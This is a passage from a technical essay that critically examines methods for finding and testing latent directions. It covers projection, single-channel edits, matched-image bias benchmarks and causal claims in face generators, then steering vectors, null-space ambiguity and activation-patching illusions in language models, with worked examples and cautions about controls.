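Finally, the classifier that measures the result may have learned the same correlation. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) found that a lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, and a grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. The paper therefore used the change in a score rather than its value. This works if the edit leaves the correlated property unchanged, but can mislead otherwise. Suppose the lipstick score equals 2 × lipstick − masculinity. Adding one unit of lipstick raises the score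 by 2 for men and women alike. But making a face one unit more masculine, with the lipstick unchanged, lowers the score by 1, just as removing half a unit of lipstick would.

Shen and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the examples and to score the edited faces. If the classifier treats both wrinkles and glasses as signs of age, the direction will add both, and the classifier will still score the edited faces as older.

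### Subtracting one direction from another

Shen and colleagues' remedy, now a standard one for face generators, removes from one direction its overlap with another. For unit vectors v1 and v2, the new direction is

v1′ = v1 − (v1ᵀv2)v2.

Suppose v1 is the age direction, v2 is the glasses direction and their cosine is 0.5. In coordinates where v2 = (0, 1) and v1 = (0.87, 0.5), v1′ = (0.87, 0). In the linear model, a step of v1 raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by 0.5. A step of v1′ raises the age score by 0.75 and leaves the glasses score unchanged. Raising the age score by 1 along v1′ takes a step of length 1.15. At a cosine of 0.9 the length would be 2.29, so separating strongly correlated properties may move the code towards the edge of its usual range.

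If the code is normally distributed and the scores are linear, comparing old and young faces matched on glasses score gives the same direction v1′ as projection does.

Holding several properties constant requires removing the overlap with all of them together. In Progressive GAN, the glasses direction has a cosine of 0.38 with age and 0.52 with gender. Subtracting 0.38 of the age direction and 0.52 of the gender direction would overcorrect, because these two directions also overlap. The result would have an overlap of −0.25 with age, so adding glasses would make faces look younger. The right amounts are 0.16 of the age direction and 0.44 of the gender direction.

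In Shen and colleagues' examples, ageing a face with the original direction tended to make it male, and the projected direction largely prevented this. Projection also let them add glasses while mostly preserving age and gender. These are selected pictures, so they show that projection can work but not how often it does.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect the same property, because a generator isn't linear. Let the age score be z1 and the glasses score be z2 + ½z1², with standard normal latents. A linear fit to the glasses score gives the direction (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the age direction (1, 0). Yet moving z1 from 0 to 2 raises the glasses score by 2, and moving it from −2 to 0 lowers the score by 2. Averaged over all codes, a step of 1 along z1 raises the glasses score by 0.5. Projecting one direction out of the other changes neither, since their cosine is already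 zero.

Shen and colleagues found that the age and glasses directions in StyleGAN's learned code w were almost perpendicular, but ageing a face still added glasses. Removing the small overlap between the directions hardly helped. If the linear boundary between faces with and without glasses were accurate everywhere, moving parallel to it couldn't add glasses, so it must be inaccurate along the path. They suggest that the complicated distribution of w may be responsible. Angles in w also have no simple statistical meaning, because its coordinates are correlated. A zero cosine between two directions therefore doesn't remove the need to move the code and check the faces.

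### Control by single channels

Wu and colleagues looked for more selective controls deeper in the generator. In StyleGAN2, a learned linear map turns w into style parameters, each of which scales one channel. A generator of 1,024 × 1,024 images has 9,088 style parameters. Of these, 6,048 act on the feature maps and the rest act on the conversion to colour.

To find a channel for a property such as grey hair, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 generated faces that scored strongly for it. They ranked the 6,048 style channels by the difference between each channel's average over these faces and its average over all faces, relative to its spread within the group. This ranking is correlational, so they then changed each of the top 30 channels and inspected the images. For 16 of 26 properties, they found at least one channel that changed the property without visibly changing others. The top-ranked channel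 did this for 14 of the 16.

They found no such channel for the other ten properties, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". For "young", they found separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. No experiment on the generator can settle which of these changes belong to ageing, so a researcher has to decide that before testing whether a direction changes only age. Most people would call wrinkles part of looking old and glasses a side effect, but a direction that changed age while holding wrinkles, grey hair and face shape constant would have little left to change.

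The search can also miss channels. It found none for arched or bushy eyebrows, but Wu and colleagues found one for each with a different method. They calculated where in the image a small change to each channel has its largest effect, and kept the channels that consistently acted on one region. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels did so.

Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called attribute dependency to compare their single channels with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. They moved 3,000 images along each channel or direction until the target property's score had changed by the same amount. They averaged the changes in the other properties' scores, dividing each change by that score's standard deviation. They also scored copies of the images that differed only in fine random texture, to account for noise in the classifiers. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, the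 single channels changed the other scores least at every strength tested.

It makes sense to compare edits that change the target property equally, because otherwise the weakest edit would look the most selective. But all three properties are among the 16 that have a single-channel control, which favours the new method. The published formula also has no absolute values, so if Wu and colleagues calculated it as written, increases and decreases in other properties could cancel out. An InterFaceGAN lipstick direction may also raise the lipstick score partly by making the face more feminine, so edits with equal scores may not add equal amounts of lipstick.

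Editing a single channel has another disadvantage for causal claims. All 9,088 style parameters are linear functions of the 512 numbers in w, so changing one parameter alone almost always produces a combination that no w can produce. The edit is more selective than moving along a direction in w, but further from what the generator does without intervention.

### Matched image series with human annotators

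Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, designed their study to allow for the possibility that their directions would change more than intended. They wanted to know which properties of a face cause errors in classifiers that label faces as male or female. These properties are confounded in real photographs. For example, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of politicians' portraits, contains very few long-haired men and almost no light-skinned women with short hair.

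Their procedure had four steps:

1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and asked people, not a classifier, to rate them.
2. They fitted a linear model for each property and made each direction perpendicular to the boundary vectors of all the others. Without this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
3. From each of 1,000 random codes, they generated a set of eight faces, with every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They call such a series of matched images a transect.
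4. People rated all 8,000 new images as well, and the analysis used these ratings in place of the values that the directions were supposed to produce.

Five people answered each of eight questions about every image, covering gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and whether the image looked fake. For 13,000 images, this produced 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours to collect and cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The ratings mattered because a direction sometimes failed to change even the property it was meant to change. In one transect, raters saw a man where the generator was supposed to produce a woman.

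Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers on different public datasets. On the real portraits, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the transects, the errors depended on gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age, while skin colour had a negligible effect. They conclude that the apparent effect of skin colour on these classifiers probably came from its correlation with hair length in the real portraits.

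The directions still had two side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably made him easier to recognise as a man and so hid any difficulty caused by the longer hair. Because people had rated facial hair, a regression could adjust for it. But turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The classifiers could use earrings to recognise dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of darker skin. The finding that skin colour hardly matters is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length matters.

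The selection of images adds some further doubt. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that looked fake or had ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length, as well as children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images. This broke up many of the matched sets and excluded the faces of ambiguous gender, on which the classifiers would probably have made the most errors.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach to face recognition, where an edit must also preserve the person's identity. Generated faces don't belong to real people, so there is no true identity to check against, and the study used people's judgments of whether two faces show the same person. These judgments were among 555,000 annotations for 48,000 pairs of images.

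### Can gender cause hair colour inside a generator?

If the gender direction also changes hair colour, one can treat this as an unwanted side effect or as a finding about the generator. Bose, Monti and Grover (2022) take the second view in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*. Their method, CAGE, infers which of two properties causes the other within a generator. They state that the conclusion applies only to the generator, which may differ from the process that produced its training data.

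CAGE sets a property by moving the code along that property's direction. For example, it defines do(male) as z + αn, where n is the gender direction. A classifier then scores the other property, and the average difference is

effect of gender on hair = E[hair score | do(male)] − E[hair score | do(female)].

CAGE calculates the effect of hair on gender in the same way and subtracts the sizes of the two effects:

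τ = |effect of gender on hair| − |effect of hair on gender|.

Using CAGE, Bose and colleagues conclude that gender is the cause if τ is positive. To test significance, they compare the result with those for 100 random directions. They report that, in a StyleGAN2 face generator, gender causes moustaches, goatees, baldness, rosy cheeks and blond hair, and age causes baldness.

The generator's causal graph has no arrow from gender to hair colour. Both are properties of the finished image and depend on z. In the linear version of CAGE, moving along the gender direction affects the hair score because the gender and hair directions overlap. This overlap is symmetric, so any difference between that effect and the effect of the hair direction on the gender score must come from something else, such as how common each property is.

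Suppose that the female and blond directions have a cosine of 0.3 and that half of all faces are female. A face is blond when its component along the blond direction exceeds 1.5, which is true of about 7% of faces. The experimenter shifts each standard normal code by 2 both forwards and backwards along one of the two directions. Shifting along the female direction changes the share of blond faces by 16.6 percentage points, while shifting along the blond direction changes the share of female faces by 45.1 points. So τ is −0.285, and under CAGE this would mean that blond hair causes gender. But the two components differ in the model only in their cut-offs, and moving the blond cut-off to 0 would make τ zero.

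The comparison with random directions can show that two properties overlap, but not which one is the cause. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so a cosine of 0.3 between the directions for two properties stands out clearly.

Bose and colleagues tested CAGE on synthetic data with a known causal order. On images of digits in which thicker strokes were made brighter, it correctly identified thickness as the cause. On a simpler dataset, they trained one model with the variables in causal order and another with the order reversed, and CAGE gave the same answer for both. They take this as a sign that a model can learn a different order from the true one. The same result would also occur if τ depended on something other than causal order.

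Raters also compared two edited versions of the same face, one with the supposed cause changed and the other with the supposed effect changed, and chose the more realistic one. They preferred changing the cause in 281 of 300 judgments for age and baldness and in 254 for gender and goatees, but in only 157 for gender and blond hair, where guessing would give about 150. Even the large majorities don't establish causation, because people may find a woman with a goatee unrealistic however the generator produces her.

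"Gender causes hair colour" can thus mean that this gender direction also changes hair colour, and by more than the hair direction changes gender. Another way of changing gender may have no such effect. In Wu and colleagues' examples, changing a single gender channel clearly changed apparent gender without affecting hairstyle. A stronger claim would be that the units that determine gender feed into the units that determine hair colour. To test that, an experimenter would have to find both groups of units, transplant the activations of the first group, and check whether the second group's activations and the hair colour change.

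### Steering language models

In a language model, a property such as politeness often belongs to the prompt, which comes before the hidden states, so it can literally change an activation. But the direction that researchers name after it may still contain other things. As noted earlier, the difference in average hidden state between prompts with and without the property can also reflect their length or tone. In a simple model described by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a hidden state is a sum of feature directions w_i, each multiplied by the value f_i of its feature. The difference is then

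v = sum over i of (average f_i with the property − average f_i without it) × w_i.

So v includes every feature whose average differs between the two sets. Collecting more prompts removes accidental differences but not systematic ones.

Contrast pairs reduce the problem by keeping the topic, length and style the same within each pair. For instance, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have equal length and almost the same words, but only the first is true. However, "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Spain", so the difference in activations may reflect familiarity as well as truth. False statements that people often repeat would help separate the two.

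Even a direction for a single feature can affect others. Shi and colleagues review evidence for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so reading out one feature also picks up others. Steering by adding αw_i changes a linear readout along w_j by α(w_iᵀw_j), which is nonzero when the two directions overlap.

Projecting out one direction can increase the unwanted change in another. Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. A unit step along the first vector raises its own readout by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. After the second vector is projected out of that step, the step raises the first readout by 0.75, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by 0.75. No direction in the plane changes only the first readout.

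However, overlap does not always affect behaviour, because later layers can filter out small amounts of interference. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one dimension stores two features that are rarely active. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. If a later unit responds only when its readout exceeds 0.5, and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the steering direction, steps shorter than 5 have no effect on it. Longer steps can affect it, so a test with weak steering can miss a side effect that appears when someone steers more strongly in the same direction.

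Sarfati and colleagues could measure a side effect of steering, overly spread-out predictions, because they knew the correct distribution. Honesty and refusal have no such exact standard, so an experimenter has to choose which other outcomes to measure, such as answer length, tone and arithmetic accuracy.

A control direction helps to interpret these outcomes. If steering towards refusal lowers arithmetic accuracy by 5 points and steering with a random vector of equal length does the same, the drop is probably a general effect of disturbing the activations.

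### What the checks can rule out

Matched pairs rule out a property as an explanation only if they really match on it, so an unmeasured property could still be responsible, as in the earrings example. Making the pairs by moving along a latent direction keeps the rest of the code the same, but doesn't guarantee that the outputs differ in only one property.

Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. Two classifiers trained on the same celebrity photographs may both confuse lipstick with femininity, so their agreement adds little. A better second measure would use different evidence, such as the colour of the lips in the image. For text, an experimenter can count words instead of asking another language model whether an answer is long.

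People can notice changes that no classifier measures, but only if the experimenter lets them report what they see. Balakrishnan and colleagues' raters answered fixed questions, none of which concerned jewellery. Showing people the images before and after an edit and asking them to describe every difference might have revealed the earrings before the main study. People's judgments also contain some of the correlations that the test is supposed to detect. If raters judge gender partly by hair length, lengthening the hair changes the gender rating even when the face stays the same, so their ratings can't show whether the direction changed one property or two.

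## Could other directions produce the same result?

In the toy generator, where the brightness is y = 2(z1 + z2), the image brightens by the same amount whether we raise z1 by 1, raise z2 by 1, or raise z1 by 2 while lowering z2 by 1. Measuring brightness therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these directions over the others.

The null-space argument states this problem in general form. For a small step, moving a latent code or hidden state by αv changes the output by αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the moved vector to the output. The null space of J contains every vector v0 for which Jv0 = 0. For any such v0,

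J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv,

so v and v + v0 have the same first-order effect. In the toy generator, J = (2, 2) and v0 = (1, −1). Adding v0 to the direction (1, 0) gives (2, −1), and subtracting it gives (0, 1), which are the two alternatives above.

The size of the null space depends on what the experimenter measures. If the moved vector has d numbers and J has rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions. If the outcome is a single number, such as a smile score or the activation of one unit, J has a rank of at most 1, so a generator with 512 latents has a 511-dimensional set of directions that raise that number equally. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has over three million values, so J can have rank 512, in which case no two directions have exactly the same effect on the whole image.

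J also changes from code to code. For the toy unit c = z1 × z2, J is (z2, z1). At the code (1, 0), moving along z1 has no effect on c, and at (0, 1), moving along z2 has no effect. No direction is in the null space at both codes, so testing more than one code can distinguish directions that are equivalent at a single code.

### Adding an orthogonal vector to a steering vector

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the null-space argument to steering. It concludes that a change in behaviour cannot show that a steering vector represents a concept, because infinitely many other vectors would change the behaviour in the same way. The proof requires the rank of J to be smaller than the number of dimensions in the hidden state. This isn't guaranteed, since a language model has far more possible next tokens than hidden dimensions.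 In practice, the paper relies on evidence that many directions have a negligible effect.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the steering vector v was the average difference in hidden state between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They generated text from 100 new prompts with and without adding a random vector perpendicular to v, then scored the trait with a classifier. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They considered effects below 0.2 negligible.

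These values are close to what chance would produce if there were no difference, since two independent sets of 100 scores with the same true mean differ by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. But the added vector may have been too short to matter. It had a length of 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state the length of v. If v had a length of 10, adding the vector would change v's direction by less than 6 degrees.

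A second test used orthogonal vectors of the same length as v and compared the logits, which are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For Qwen and formality, steering with v moved the logits a distance of 43.7, and adding the orthogonal vector moved them another 40.9. Across the ten combinations of model and trait, the orthogonal vector moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did. The outputs were therefore far from identical, regardless of what the classifiers measured.

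Venkatesh and Kurapath also replaced v with a random vector of equal length, which put the logits 57.8 away from those produced by v. Because 40.9 is smaller than 57.8, they conclude that orthogonal vectors disturb the output less than random ones. But the replacement also removes v. If v and the random vector change the logits in perpendicular directions, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60. The orthogonal vector would therefore have produced a smaller distance even if it disturbed the output no less than a random vector does.

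Trait scores can still be similar when the logits differ this much. A formality classifier reduces a whole text to one number, and a random change spread over thousands of logits does not necessarily make the text more or less formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath give this explanation, comparing v to a steady wind and the added vector to turbulence. The explanation is plausible, but it implies that the vectors are equivalent only for the trait being measured.

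Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect. They recorded hidden states for 200 prompts, found that the states varied noticeably in only about 60 directions for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, and treated the remaining directions as inert. But 200 hidden states, one per prompt, can vary in at most 199 directions, whatever the model does. Moving along a direction in which the hidden states rarely vary can also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimated null space is that of the Jacobian.

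Two further results are hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, a vector found by PCA had a cosine of −0.54 with v but gave similar classifier scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could also have been 0.54. The similar scores could mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much. In another test, the difference between steering with and without the orthogonal vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to variable classifier scores, but the measure, Cohen's d, already divides by the standard deviation. The null-space argument doesn't depend on these experiments, but they don't show how many directions are interchangeable in practice.

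### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured the sensitivity of the output directly. They define the expression of a concept as the total probability of the possible next tokens that express it. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't". The expression is the sum of r_i p_i over all tokens, where p_i is the probability of token i, and r_i is 1 if the token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise.

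A small step v changes the logit of token i by δ_i, the i-th entry of Jv. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

change in p_i ≈ p_i(δ_i − δ̄), where δ̄ = sum of p_j δ_j.

Adding up these changes for the concept's tokens gives the sum of p_i r_i(δ_i − δ̄), which is the covariance of r and δ when each token counts in proportion to its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

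change in expression ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the step changes the logits in any way. Responsiveness is how much the context allows the concept's probability to change, and it's greatest when the concept's tokens have a total probability of one half. Alignment is how well the changes in the logits match the concept.

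For example, suppose the concept's tokens have a total probability of 0.2, and v raises each of their logits by 1 per unit of length and leaves other tokens' logits unchanged. Capacity and responsiveness are both √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, alignment is 1, and the expression grows at a rate of 0.16. If the tokens have a total probability of only 0.001, capacity and responsiveness both fall to about 0.032, and the rate falls to about 0.001, so the same direction has about 160 times less effect.

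Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). They used the participation ratio to summarise how many directions the output is sensitive to. The ratio would be 25 if 25 directions mattered equally and the others not at all. Its median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. The other 99% may still have an effect. If one direction has a sensitivity of 1 and a thousand others have 0.001 each, the thousand together account for half the total, but the participation ratio is only 4. In Shafran and Geva's measurements, a concept direction found by subtracting average hidden states had 90% more capacity than a random direction, so the random direction had more than half the capacity of the concept direction.

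They then steered the models in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the highest and lowest quarters of each factor. When only capacity was low, the concept's expression rose by 84% less than when all three factors were high. When only responsiveness was low, it rose by 95% less. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could suppress it.

These falls follow from the formula when steps are small, and the experiment shows that they persist for steps of practical size. The percentages don't measure the effect of changing one factor alone, because passages with low responsiveness may differ from the rest in other ways.

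Shafran and Geva conclude that causal influence depends on the context as well as the direction. Their best evidence comes from comparing the most effective directions for the same concept in different contexts. In early layers, these directions were nearly perpendicular. A direction taken from one context had less than 10% of the alignment of the recipient context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

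The effect of adding a direction can depend heavily on its position in the prompt. One prompt states that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. Adding the direction for green at the word "green" had a 3.2 times larger first-order effect on the answer than adding it at the final token. The final token had the greatest capacity, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

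This dependence on context also limits the null-space argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts can't remove the ambiguity, but they assume that all prompts share a null space. If the sensitive directions differ between contexts, a vector that has no effect in one context may have an effect in another. In Gemma, whose hidden state has 3,584 dimensions, about 145 contexts would cover the whole space if each added 25 new sensitive directions. Real contexts share some sensitive directions, so more would be needed, and some directions may have no effect in any context.

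Restricting probes to high-capacity directions also improves steering. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes to detect each concept using only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Compared with ordinary probes, the median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore use many directions that help to recognise a concept but do little to produce it. However, the restricted probes often steered only about as well as an existing, simpler method, which uses the difference between average hidden states.

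### Patching along a misleading direction

A direction can also change the output by combining two components, neither of which would work alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this for patching along a direction, which copies only one component of an activation from another run. If v has length 1, the patched activation is

h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v,

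where h comes from the run being changed and h′ from the other run.

Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer has three units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2h2 + h3. In ordinary runs, h3 carries the input to the output. h1 also equals x, but the output does not depend on it. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is always 0 in ordinary runs.

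Suppose x is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run with x′ = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h1 and h2. The activations along this direction differ between the runs only because h1 differs, but the patch changes both units equally. It adds (2, 2, 0) to the original activations (1, 0, 1), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x′ because the patch turns the difference in h1 into a change in h2, but the match could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction. Copying either unit alone would leave the output at 1, because h1 does not affect the output and h2 is 0 in both runs.

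Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as the earlier one about Mary and John, in which the model must name the person who receives the drink. They patched between sentences that differ in which name comes first, using distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the most effective direction. They ran one search in the feed-forward part of layer 8, where a matrix maps 3,072 activations to the 768 numbers of the hidden state. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on the feed-forward output. They ran another search in the hidden state after layer 8.

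The score is the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that disappeared, so a score above 100% means the model came to prefer the other name.

| What they copied | Feed-forward layer | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the original preference. No part of the hidden state is disconnected from all later layers, so for the direction there, Makelov and colleagues removed the part ignored by three attention heads known to copy the correct name. This made little difference.

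Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. The direction it found had a stronger effect than the one in the trained layer. This suggests that the layer's place in the network matters more than its learned weights. If earlier parts of the network pass information to later parts through connections that bypass a layer, that layer's activations usually vary with the information too. DAS can then combine this variation with a dormant direction that affects the later parts. They therefore expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between parts that pass information this way.

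### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include all five researchers who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how a network represents information. They argue that good explanations also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the unit h3 corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is faithful. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), since the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on 2h2 + h3. Patching along the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

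This loss depends on the choice of scale. If (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to a length of 1, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 and nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues expect such rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it makes it smaller. The test still fails in this network, because the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling. The network has only one output, so the connected parts of both directions lie along (0, 2, 1) and differ only in length. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs and different directions can have different connected parts.

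Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward layer removed 46.7% of the preference for the correct name but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything relevant, since a preference can halve without changing the answer, as when the probabilities of two names move from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.5025 and 0.4975. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so an effect of this size from one component is substantial.

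Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which is more open to criticism. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction may only insert the second answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The name experiment doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

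The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as a real component. Makelov and colleagues concede that the misleading direction takes over the role of h3 if the coordinates of the three-unit network are rotated. The GPT-2 layer could also be described as containing two signals that normally cancel, both about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar cancelling signals would have to exist in many layers, including one with random weights. Wu and colleagues accept that such directions are common but see no reason to dismiss them.

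Both sides can agree that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether it reveals a variable that the layer represents. The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on the narrower question of whether this layer carries the order of the names in ordinary runs. Copying the whole layer didn't transfer the order, and random weights worked at least as well.

### Limits on learning and testing directions

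Similar ambiguities arise when a generator learns its latents. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent standard normal latents, with z1 controlling an object's size and z2 its colour. Then u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A second generator could take u1 and u2, convert them back to z1 and z2, and run the first generator. Changing either u1 or u2 would change both size and colour, but the second generator would produce the same images as the first with the same frequencies, so no collection of unlabelled images could show which generator has the right latents.

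In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for unsupervised disentanglement, which tries to learn a separate latent for each factor from unlabelled data. Whenever the latents are independent, there is a way to mix them completely without changing their distribution. Learning the intended factors therefore requires assumptions about the model or the data. An experimenter can still measure what z1 does in a given generator, but can't conclude that z1 must be the natural variable for size just because the generator learned it without labels.

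An alignment map translates between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, and a map that is too flexible can also make the test misleading. DAS uses a rotation. If the map can instead be any reversible function, it can do the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. Suppose a layer only stores two bits, x1 and x2, and later layers output 1 if the bits differ. A map can turn the pair (x1, x2) into (d, x2), where d is 1 if the bits differ. Swapping d between runs and converting back always gives the predicted output, even though the map computed d and the layer did not. No rotation of x1 and x2 gives d as one of the coordinates.

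According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that methods of this kind can produce explanations even for random networks. The paper also reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including some for random networks. Many of these explanations remained when they kept only those that were accurate and minimal. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features in untrained language models.

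The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple testing, the analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. When the activations were averaged for each of 300 sentences from film reviews, some components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

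Correcting for multiple testing would deal with the weak correlations but not necessarily with the probe. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of a sentence's word vectors retains information about which words the sentence contains. A probe can learn that "terrible" usually means a negative review even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

Untrained generators are a useful control because moving almost any latent changes almost every activation even in a generator with random weights, so such a change alone is not evidence of anything learned in training. The experimenter can create several generators with the same architecture and new random weights, repeat the whole search for a direction and a unit in each, and compare the best result from each with the one from the trained generator. If training makes no difference, the trained generator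 has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of 20 untrained ones.

An untrained generator works as a control for activations but not for smiles, because it doesn't produce faces. For output properties such as smiles, the experimenter can randomise only the layer being studied, shuffle the labels used to find the direction, or use a generator from early in training. Shuffling the labels shows what the search finds when they carry no information, while randomising the layer shows whether the result requires that layer's learned weights.

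### Narrowing the set of directions

Measuring more outcomes usually rules out alternative directions. In the toy generator, raising z1 and raising z2 have the same effect on brightness. But unit a equals z1 alone, so every direction gives a different result when a is recorded along with brightness. Each additional score, unit or pixel that responds in a new way reduces the null space by one dimension. With 512 latents, eliminating the null space at a single code takes at least 512 such measurements.

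Experimenters can also compute J directly instead of inferring its null space from how activations vary. For StyleGAN's learned code w, 512 Jacobian-vector products give the whole matrix at one code. Summing JᵀJ over many codes shows which directions have little effect at any of them. Larger steps also help distinguish directions, because two directions with the same first-order effect may have different effects over larger distances. If y = z1 + z2², the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same slope at the origin, but a step of 2 raises y by 2 along (1, 0) and by 6 along (1, 1).

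An experimenter can exclude misleading directions like the one in GPT-2 by requiring that the part of the direction that varies in ordinary runs is also the part that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues checked this for the direction that DAS found in the hidden state. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the three name-copying heads, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. They also checked which earlier components change the hidden state along the DAS direction. When the order of the names changed, only the attention heads already known to signal that order contributed differently. They recommend searching in the hidden state because everything passed on at that position must go through it, whereas information can bypass a feed-forward layer.

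Other ways of choosing among directions rest on assumptions. The experimenter can choose the shortest vector that has a given effect. In the toy generator, the shortest vector that increases brightness by 2 is (0.5, 0.5). For a standard normal code, this is also the least unusual shift that has that effect. This doesn't show that the generator treats z1 and z2 as one variable, and in a learned code such as w, the shortest vector depends on how the experimenter scales the coordinates. Preferring directions that change few units has a similar weakness, because several equally sparse directions may work.

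*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two remedies. If the allowed explanations are too flexible, restricting them helps, for example by allowing only rotations as alignment maps. If several mechanisms in the network can each produce the result, the experimenter needs more varied interventions. Asking fewer questions never helps, because every explanation that is correct on all the original questions is also correct on the smaller set.

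When several directions remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For a smile direction, an experimenter could refit the direction on different samples of faces, report the angles between the refitted directions, and show which ones change both the smile and the activation of interest on new latent codes. If two nearly perpendicular directions pass every test, the data support a claim about the plane containing them but not about either direction alone.
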